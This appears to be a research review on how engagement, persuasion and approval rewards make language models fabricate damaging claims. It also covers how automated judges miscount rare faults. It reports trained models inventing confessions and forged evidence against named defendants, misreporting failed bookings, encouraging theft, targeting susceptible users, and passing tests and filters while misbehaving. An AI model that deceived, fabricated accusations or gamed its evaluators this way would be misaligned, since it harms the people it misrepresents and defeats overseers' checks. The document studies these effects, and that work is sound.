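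Another 2026 figure shows why the definition of a hallucination rate matters. On AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%. GPT-5.5's two figures add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate cannot be a share of all questions. It may instead be wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, in which case GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* explains that the test asks expert-level questions in fields such as law and health, so it does not measure errors about people.

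In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models confuse similar scientists. For each question, they wrote a paragraph that fitted two scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the model to choose. Across 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The models had no web search. In many of the errors, the model chose the wrong scientist even though it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Because the models only had to pick a name, the test does not show how often they would mix up the two scientists when writing a biography.

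Testing a model on invented subjects requires no answer key, because anything the model claims about them counts as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen invented terms and events by recombining parts of real names, then discarded any result that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens (words or word fragments). They did not invent people, so a tester would have to extend the method to people. A plausible made-up name may belong to a real private person whom the collection never mentions, and the test could then produce an accusation against that person.

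Sun and colleagues come closest to the full procedure. They split models' replies into claims about one person and classify each claim as a restatement of the given facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were stereotypes or fabrications. However, the people are fictional users, and an unsupported claim such as "prefers quiet cafés" can be harmless.

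### How errors vary with fame

Min and colleagues found in 2023 that biographies of rarer subjects contained a larger share of unsupported facts. This fits the proof by Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once in the training text.

Hu and colleagues describe another way fame can matter. In their mathematical account, a model chooses between two candidates based partly on how often each one, and the associations around it, appeared in pre-training. A strong association can then outweigh a decisive detail in the prompt. For example, a model asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" may still answer Einstein, because his name and relativity so often appear together. The same mechanism could lead a model to attribute a famous criminal's record to an unknown namesake, but this is an extrapolation, since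 the test covers scientists and contains no criminal records.

Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with real but rare ones and concluded that the invented ones can stand in for rare ones when testing how models behave at the limits of their knowledge. Models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a good score may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

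When a model declines to answer some questions, the error rate among its answers doesn't fully show how fame relates to harm. Suppose a model answers every question about a senator and gets 5% wrong, but answers only one in ten questions about private people and gets half of those wrong. In both cases, 5% of all questions get a wrong answer. If a new reward makes the model answer half of the questions about private people, and half of its answers are still wrong, their rate rises to 25%. The senator's rate stays at 5%, so a test limited to famous people would miss the increase.

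None of these tests provides an error rate for private individuals. PersonQA may include some less famous people, but OpenAI's cards do not break down the results by fame.

### Automated judges and their errors

People cannot read tens of thousands of replies, so researchers use a probe, which is a question put to a second model about whether a text has a given fault. A probe for this subject might be "Does this text accuse an identifiable person of wrongdoing that the attached sources do not support?" Models are less reliable when they check their own work. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its own claims as stereotypes or fabrications, while an independent judge classed 48.7% of them that way.

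A judge that looks accurate can still overcount false and damaging claims. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound texts it passes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies contain a false and damaging claim, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 80 of the faulty replies, but also 2% of the 9,900 sound ones, or 198. Only 29% of the 278 flags are correct, and the raw count gives a rate of 2.8%, almost three times the true rate of 1%.

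If the tester knows the judge's errors, simple algebra recovers the true rate. With q for the flagged share, the estimate is

true rate = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the corrected rate is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where the same problem arises with rare diseases.

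When the fault is rare, a small error in the judge's assumed specificity can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the real specificity is 97.5% and the tester assumes 98%, the estimate is 1.6% instead of 1%. To measure a specificity of about 98% to within half a percentage point, people would have to check roughly 3,000 sound replies by hand. Having people review every flagged reply is often easier. In the example, they would read 278 replies, confirm 80 as faulty, and divide by the sensitivity of 0.8 to get an estimate of 100 faulty replies. They would still need a sample of faulty replies to measure the sensitivity.

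Real judges can be much worse than the one in this example. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 9,852 items in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. One task was to decide whether a reply contained claims that its source contradicted or did not support. A cheap judge, labelled pplx, raised false alarms on 3.2% of sound replies and missed 31.5% of faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol raised false alarms on 28.8% of sound replies and missed 5.9% of faulty ones. Averaging sensitivity and specificity hides this difference, because both judges score about 82.7%.

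About 35% of the replies in that task were faulty, so 92% of pplx's flags were right. If the same judge were looking for a fault found in 1% of replies, only about 18% of its flags would be right. GPT-6 Sol would flag 29% of all replies, and only about 3% of those flags would be right. A judge that performs well on a benchmark where many replies are faulty can therefore be almost useless for counting rare accusations, unless people check what it flags.

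Testers can also validate a judge against human labels, as El and Zou did with their probes. Sun and colleagues had a person label 400 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person and the judge agreed on whether a claim went beyond the evidence in 95.0% of cases. The sample contained 100 claims from each of the judge's four categories, so the judge had faulted half of them. When a fault is rare, a sample like this contains too few texts that the judge passed to show how many faults it misses.

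### Isolating the effect of a reward

To find out whether an engagement-based reward causes false claims, a researcher trains two copies of one model in the same way, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, but with different rewards. One copy trains on the engagement signal. The other, the control, trains on a neutral reward, such as one that picks the winner of each pair of replies at random. The researcher then gives the original model and both copies the same test prompts about people, none of which appeared in training.

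The control is needed because further training can change a model's behaviour regardless of what it rewards. Suppose the original makes false and damaging claims in 1% of its replies, the engagement-trained copy in 2% and the control in 1.4%. Anyone comparing only the original and the engagement-trained copy would attribute the whole one-point increase to the reward, although 0.4 points came from the training process itself. All versions should have web search switched off, or use the same saved search results, because the web changes from day to day.

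The choice of test prompts matters just as much. Williams and colleagues found that standard evaluations could miss models that had learned to manipulate users. A test that asks for neutral biographies might likewise miss a model that has learned to support accusations.

Changes in the judge's accuracy can also look like changes in the model. Hosking and colleagues found that people miss more errors in assertive texts, and tone might also affect an automated judge's accuracy. Suppose training on engagement makes the model's style more dramatic but leaves its true rate of false or damaging claims at 1%, and the judge's specificity falls from 98% to 97% on the new style. Flags then rise from 2.8% to 3.8%. A researcher who applied the old correction would report a true rate of about 2.3%, more than double the real one. Researchers therefore have to measure the judge's errors separately for each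 version of the model.

Rare faults also require large samples. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

replies from each model. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is about 2,300. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, it is about 7,700.

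These figures assume perfect judging. With the judge from the earlier example, a rise in the true rate from 1% to 2% would raise the share of replies flagged from only 2.8% to 3.6%, and the researcher would need about 7,900 replies per model. If people check every flag and reject the false alarms, about 2,900 replies per model are enough.

Testing more names provides more information than collecting more replies to the same prompt, because a model that invents a crime for Venn once may well do so again. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of replies required rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, from 2,300 to about 4,400.

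Even a very large sample from one trained model shows only that model's error rate. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so a second run with the same reward might produce a different rate. To attribute a change to the reward, researchers have to train several models with each reward and check that error rates differ more between the two groups than within them.

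## What happens when a model is trained to win an audience?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win the approval of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, then measured how much false or harmful text the models wrote. Because the reward is audience approval, this is a study of engagement. It involves real people more directly than most such studies, because the models wrote speeches for real US congressional candidates and posts about real news stories.

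Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces the title of El and Zou's paper to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, lists the paper for 2026.

### How the models learned from their readers

Two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and posts from CNN or Daily Mail articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions called for accuracy as well as success. For posts, the goal was to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

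During training, the model wrote two messages about each source text, reasoning in writing before each one. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers, who each commented on the two messages and picked one. The two published examples of these readers are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the election task, the prompt told readers that two candidates were running, but both speeches came from the same biography, so readers were choosing between two ways of presenting one person.

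El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Here, rejection fine-tuning used the message that most readers preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it, and minimised

L_RFT = −average of log π(m | a).

In this formula, a is the source text, m is the winning message with its reasoning, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes m given a.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the readers wrote about the two messages:

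L_TFB = L_RFT − λ · average of [log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)].

The t's are the 20 readers' comments, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, and λ is the weight of the comments, which was set to 1. Comments may show details that a reader's choice of the winning pitch can't, such as that the reader liked the mention of a material or a price.

After training, each model competed against its untrained version on the test texts. GPT-4o then compared every message with its source text and answered a set of probes.

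### What changed after training

The gains were modest. The largest was on social media, where Qwen won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version after training on text feedback. Llama did best in elections, with 54.9%, and in sales, with 56.3%. Qwen hardly improved in sales.

The table shows the share of messages in which GPT-4o found each fault.

| Probe | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
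|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
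| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

After training, Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. A commenter on Language Log rightly complained of "spurious precision" in that percentage, since one post more or fewer in the untrained model's count would have changed the increase to about 172% or 206%. Llama's rate of social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, or from about 80 posts to 57. Election disinformation rose by between 22% and 27%, or 13 to 16 more speeches in 1,024.

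Some figures paired in the paper's abstract come from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain came from Llama after text feedback, but both increases came from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which raised vote share by only 2.4 percentage points. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation. That gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

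### How far the result holds

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. In elections, the models gained more votes on average from these readers than from the film characters: 4.75 points rather than 3.29 with rejection fine-tuning, and 6.00 rather than 3.96 with text feedback. Election disinformation did not change on average, falling by 12.0% in one case and rising by 7.9%, 2.0% and 2.0% in the others. A model can therefore win more votes without inventing more figures. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales increased on average with both kinds of reader, so those findings are more robust.

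The repeat also gives an idea of how much the rates vary by chance. Readers have no influence on what an untrained model writes, so its rate should be about the same whoever the readers are. For social media disinformation it was not:

| Model | Readers | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Film characters | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
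| Llama | Film characters | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

After text feedback, Qwen's rate was 4.79% with both kinds of reader. The reported increases, 188.6% with film characters and 77.4% with demographic profiles, differ only because the starting rates did. The two starting rates average 2.2%, so text feedback slightly more than doubled Qwen's rate. That effect is still substantial, and too large for the sampling of posts to explain.

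After text feedback, all four rates were between 4.8% and 5.7%, although the starting rates ranged from 1.7% to 7.8%. Perhaps the simulated readers liked a certain amount of numerical detail, and training moved each model towards it. If so, the same reward would increase invention in models that started with a low rate and reduce it in models that started with a high one. El and Zou did not test this explanation.

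The election result is less certain. The sample-size formula in the previous section gives about 5,800 speeches from each model to reliably detect a rise from 5.70% to 6.97%, and this study had 1,024. All four increases point the same way, but each pair shares one untrained model as its baseline, so the four are not independent.

The study also lacks the control described earlier, a copy trained on randomly chosen winners, so something other than the readers' choices may have caused some of the change. The averages cover three runs of the probes, so their spread reflects variation in GPT-4o's verdicts and doesn't measure how much the results would differ if the model were trained again.

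People checked 20 examples for each probe, 10 positive and 10 negative. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 examples for each of four probes and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This suggests that GPT-4o handles obvious cases well, but the sample is far too small to show whether it judged the trained models' livelier style differently from the original.

El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated readers' preferences. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions by the untrained Llama with descriptions by the version trained on text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although they cover only 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than it looks. Because the trial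 measured preference and covered only sales, it cannot show whether the invented details won people over, or whether voters and social media users would respond the same way. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

### What the probes could miss about people

None of the five probes tested whether a message damaged anyone's reputation. The two disinformation probes checked only whether the text introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that the source did not explicitly contain. In one published example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the model trained on text feedback wrote that the attack had killed 80. The probes would count an invented number of criminal convictions the same way.

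This measure would also miss false accusations that contain no numbers. One of the sample articles reports the tennis player Roger Federer's doubts about moving the French Open. A post that correctly gave his age would count as disinformation if the article had omitted it, but a post that attributed a made-up insult to him would pass. The reported rates could therefore overstate or understate the number of false claims about people.

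In the election task, the models wrote as the candidate ("I'm running for Congress"), so an invented achievement would flatter the candidate and mislead voters. The risk of defamation is to the other people a speech mentions. One biography in the data describes a former prosecutor whose trials sent a state senator and 12 other defendants to prison. The probe would flag a speech that changed the 12 to 20, but it would miss one that falsely accused an opponent of taking bribes, unless the speech mentioned a sum.

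The published examples show the models becoming more hostile. One speech called the candidate a defender of the Constitution before training, but afterward had the candidate standing up to "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that posts about political opponents spread further. However, the target in this example is a political group, and no probe counted attacks on individuals.

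Nobody appears to have published an independent replication by early October 2026. Two simulations without such training suggest that an audience's taste for exaggeration or hostility depends heavily on the setting. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), AI buyers chose between offers from competing platforms. When platforms offered the same item but presented it in different styles, exaggeration won 79.7% of the comparisons. That is close to the 80% assumed in the earlier calculation for sensational drafts, but it applies to products.

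*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that, on a social network of AI agents, accounts that posted toxic messages received somewhat more engagement overall than accounts that did not. But 80% of those toxic accounts received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% received far more on their toxic posts. A model trained on the likes that one of these accounts received might learn to insult people or to stop insulting them, depending on the account.

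### Training a prosecutor to convince a juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which false claims are very likely to damage a named person. The models played the prosecutor in real criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Their reward depended on what a simulated juror believed, so it closely resembles a like or a vote.

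Each of the 1,221 cases comes with the charge and a list of evidence. The prosecutor was Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror. In each of three rounds the prosecutor made an argument, and the juror replied and stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The researchers trained the prosecutor for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases, with the reward

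μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f,

where μ₀ is the juror's starting belief, μ₃ the belief after the last round, and f a score for following the required format. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward contained nothing for honesty.

Training made the prosecutors very persuasive. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's belief by 49 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 37. After training, both raised it by 86. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game the trained Qwen3-4B played with a stubborn juror contained some false information, as did 73% of its games with a neutral juror.

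This count is a better guide to false accusations than El and Zou's probe. Wei and colleagues counted a claim as fabricated if it presented a specific, checkable fact, such as a person, object, document, date or number, that appeared nowhere in the evidence. They did not count unfair conclusions drawn from real evidence.

In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge had been tried for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed, and the defence said a misunderstanding had turned into a fight. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no confession. The trained model then invented a confession, a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also invented surveillance video from a public house, although such video did not exist at the time.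 In a forgery case, a trained model made up a document examiner, bank records and a confession under oath.

In this experiment, rewarding the model based on a reader's response increased false and damaging claims about real, named people, although they died long ago. The model's role was already to accuse, so the reward only had to make its attacks more effective. This limits what the result shows about other kinds of text, such as a neutral biography, where the model isn't asked to attack anyone.

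The juror was also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, so the juror could doubt the prosecutor's arguments but had no reason to doubt the evidence itself. The share of errors caught, in the terms of the earlier guessing example, was therefore close to zero by design. Someone reading about a stranger is in a similar position, but a real juror, who also hears from a defence lawyer, is not. Wei and colleagues list the simulated jurors and the small models among the study's limits.

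The effect spread beyond the courtroom. The researchers also had the trained prosecutors persuade a buyer to view a house and a patient to take nutritional advice. Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled in both tasks, even though it had trained on neither. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, showed a similar pattern in the trials.

Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 games to see which tactics were associated with a rise in the juror's belief, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. False information, distortion of real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics with the strongest association. Legitimate tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger rises. These are correlations, but they suggest that honest persuasion was possible and that the reward did not favor it over dishonest tactics.

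The models did not always seem able to identify their own fabrications. The researchers took 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether the claims were true. The models got worse at this as training went on, even though the fabrications became easier to spot. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own. A trained model may therefore repeat an accusation that it can no longer identify as false.

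One weakness is in the counting, because the model that played the juror also audited the games. People reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, but those games came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misconduct. The review included no games from the models trained on belief alone, which produced the main result.

### What the safeguards achieved

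Wei and colleagues first told the models what not to do by giving them definitions of 31 legitimate and 11 forbidden tactics. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. Training the models beforehand on 614 examples of clean argument reduced it further, by up to 45.1%. Most of the improvement disappeared once the models were trained with the juror's belief as the reward. In one game, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented the judge with an invented letter.

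Adding a penalty to the reward worked better. The model lost 0.3 points for each forbidden tactic the auditor found in a game. After 200 steps, the number of these tactics had fallen by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. The number fell by 72.1% and 60.5% when the models had first learned from clean examples from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini.

The penalty limited how persuasive the models became. Training with it increased the rise in the juror's belief by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B. Without the penalty, and under the ordinary prompt, the increases were about 76% and 132%. Learning from GPT-5.4-mini's examples recovered part of the loss, bringing the increases with the penalty to 31.0% and 48.5%. In the Gutteridge case, the model trained this way did not use the invented note. Its argument relied on the clothes under the bed and the defendants' lies to the constable, and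 after two rounds the juror put the probability of guilt at 82%.

Pressure on the juror declined more than distortion and invention did, perhaps partly because of how the penalty works. If a forged confession raises the juror's belief by 50 points, the model gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so the forgery still increases its reward. Further inventions in the same game add no penalty, because the penalty depends only on whether any false information occurred. Penalizing each fabricated claim would fix this, but Wei and colleagues did not try it. They also used the same auditor to impose the penalty and to measure the result, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what that auditor detects.

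The third safeguard trained the models to recognise fabrications while they learned to persuade. They became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, yet used forbidden tactics about as often as before. A model that can identify a false accusation may still make it if doing so earns more reward.

A company that offers training as a service can also refuse certain jobs. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A rule based on subject matter protects politicians at most, and it would not protect Orla Venn if someone trained a model to write popular posts about a rowing club.

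### Instructing a model compared with training it

A business can also push a model towards its commercial goals without any training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models to review reports from a fictional manufacturer with ambiguous signs of a safety problem. In some of the 3,600 trials, an extra paragraph gave the model the primary objective of maximising profitability. With that paragraph, models dismissed the risk more often, by 6.8 percentage points, and recommendations to alert the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The study included no claims about real people and no reward signal, so it cannot show how engagement training affects such claims.

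The difference between instructing a model and training it matters when someone investigates a bad output. The investigator can read an instruction, and the operator can delete it and run the same model again. The effect of the instruction also varied widely in So's trials, where three of the eight models barely changed. The effect of training can outlast the task that caused it, as the house viewings showed. An instruction to be honest doesn't reliably undo that effect, since El and Zou's models and Wei and colleagues' prosecutors had such instructions throughout.

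## What happens when a model is trained to please the person using it?

The simulated voters and jurors in the previous section had no connection to the people they read about, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel is usually part of it, and also rates the answer.

The experiments on user approval did not count false claims about real people.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues studied what a model learns when a developer keeps retraining it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The study dates from 2024, so it is evidence of what such training can do rather than of how current chatbots behave.

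Collecting ratings from real users would have been expensive and, in some of the situations, unethical. The researchers therefore had a model play the user. In three of the four settings this was Llama-3-8B-Instruct again, and in the fourth it was GPT-4o-mini. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. Since a model gives every possible rating some probability, the researchers could use the average:

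r = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10),

where P(k) is the probability of the rating k. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. In most runs, that meant 10 of each from every 160 conversations.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes a model more likely to write the approved replies and less likely to write the rejected ones. It does not need two replies to the same prompt, so it suits users' ratings of single replies. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

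| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A wish to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which fails because of a technical error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the drawbacks |
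| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one published example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether she may take medication from work and sell it. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

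In the political setting, the simulated users held liberal, conservative, socialist or far-right opinions. The model often agreed with them before training, and agreed more strongly as training went on. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B, also became more harmful in these experiments.

### How a model learns whom to please

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This was unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer honest advice, so the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded such replies. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to give nearly everyone else proper advice.

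The model could tell susceptible users from others because each conversation came with notes about the user, and the notes on susceptible users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up runs, where half the users were susceptible, even a favourite colour was enough of a cue, and the model learned to encourage people who liked red and advise people who liked blue. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation, and it gave harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

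A short calculation shows why a cue matters so much. Suppose that a harmful reply raises the rating from a susceptible user by g and lowers the rating from anyone else by l. If a share s of users is susceptible, giving everyone the harmful reply changes the average rating by

s · g − (1 − s) · l.

When g and l are equal, this is positive only if more than half of users are susceptible. If only 2% are, the harmful reply scores lower. Suppose that a cue appears in the messages of 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others. About 65% of the users who show the cue are then susceptible, so the harmful reply scores higher with them. If the cue appears in 5% of the others, the figure falls to about 27% and the harmful reply scores lower again. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small group can shape a model's behaviour if something in the conversation identifies its members.

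An accusation could be such a cue. A user who writes "I know it was Orla" reveals much more clearly which answer will please him than a user who mentions a favourite colour. In a similar case from the published conversations, a user is furious with a coworker called Sarah, who "accidentally" spilled coffee on some important documents, and wonders whether to shout at her. The model earns approval in this setting by encouraging the outburst. Williams and colleagues scored whether replies encouraged harmful behaviour but did not examine what the replies claimed about the fictional Sarah, so their results cannot show whether the model also started to claim that she spilled the coffee on purpose.

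### Why tests and filters missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on their trained models. The first checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether its praise for a poem, an argument or a maths solution depends on the user having written it. The third measures how abusive the model's text is when it completes a sentence. Training often barely changed the scores. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the trained model was indistinguishable from the original on these tests.

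According to the researchers, the model misbehaved only in response to certain cues, which the test prompts did not contain. The tests also measure different faults. The reply to the pharmacist is warm and polite, so it would probably pass a toxicity test, and it contains no wrong quiz answer. A friendly reply that supports an accusation against Orla Venn could pass for the same reasons.

Adding standard safety examples during training did little to reduce the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve its test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

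The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let many of these replies through, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the booking error.

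Filtering had this effect because it removed the obvious ways to win approval but left subtle manipulation, which received the best ratings among the remaining conversations, so training reinforced it. A filter for accusations might fail in the same way, though the experiment did not test this. If the filter removed "Orla is a thief" but passed "Trust your instincts about Orla", the insinuation could become the most rewarded of the remaining replies.

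When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading that reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either.

### Claims that please the user

A model trained for approval can also start to make factual claims without any basis. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth.

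A shopper wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. It knew that the product had the feature, knew that it did not, or had no information. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF training for user satisfaction, with 1,200 scenarios for each condition. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, and how often it admitted that this was unknown.

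| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Admitted not knowing, before | Admitted not knowing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Positive claims made without knowledge quadrupled, and those contrary to the facts rose almost sixfold. Because the three conditions were equally common, the table also shows what share of its positive claims the assistant had grounds for. That share fell from 73% before RLHF to 39% afterwards, little better than the 33% it would have had by always saying yes.

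The assistant did not seem to have become confused about the products. The researchers estimated its belief from the probability it gave to each answer in a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what it told the shopper. Their index is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|,

so 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 means that they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Most of the change was in what the model claimed, not in what it appeared to believe. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, the trained prosecutors became worse at recognising their own fabrications. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained for approval will still be able to correct itself when someone asks.

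True statements also became more misleading. The researchers measured how well shoppers' purchases served them. Replies that misled by selecting true facts lowered that measure by 0.49 points before RLHF and 0.89 points after it, making them more harmful than unsupported claims. A similar reply about a person might say that Venn resigned two weeks after the auditors arrived but leave out that she had announced her departure months earlier.

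None of this was about people. The shopper always hopes for a yes, but someone asking about Venn may hope to hear that she is honest or that she is guilty. If the same mechanism applied to people, the model would invent a clean record of her for one user and a suspicious one for another. The shop setting may also exaggerate the effect, because the shopper couldn't check a claim before rating it. Unsupported claims rose by 55.6% in the shop but by only 9.4% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant. Both figures depend on an automated judge's assessment of a quality on which human raters agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

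Real people can also approve of a model more without getting better answers, as Wen and colleagues found in 2024 with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. Learning the reward from careful raters did not solve the problem. When they trained a model on ratings from people who had been told to take as much time as they needed, human approval rose by 6.0 percentage points, but correctness again hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

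In a third experiment, the model wrote computer programs. People tend to check a program with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. Human judges' approval rose by 14.3 points, but correctness did not rise as much. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. The judges could run the code and had ten minutes for each program, but they were still wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%.

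The judges in these reading and programming tests were trying to find the right answer, but someone who complains to a chatbot about a colleague may be looking for support instead.

### Taking sides against someone who is absent

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, directly examines personal disputes. The final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, adds a third experiment to the two described earlier. The paper tests models that were already trained, so it does not show how any reward changed their behavior.

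The researchers first measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

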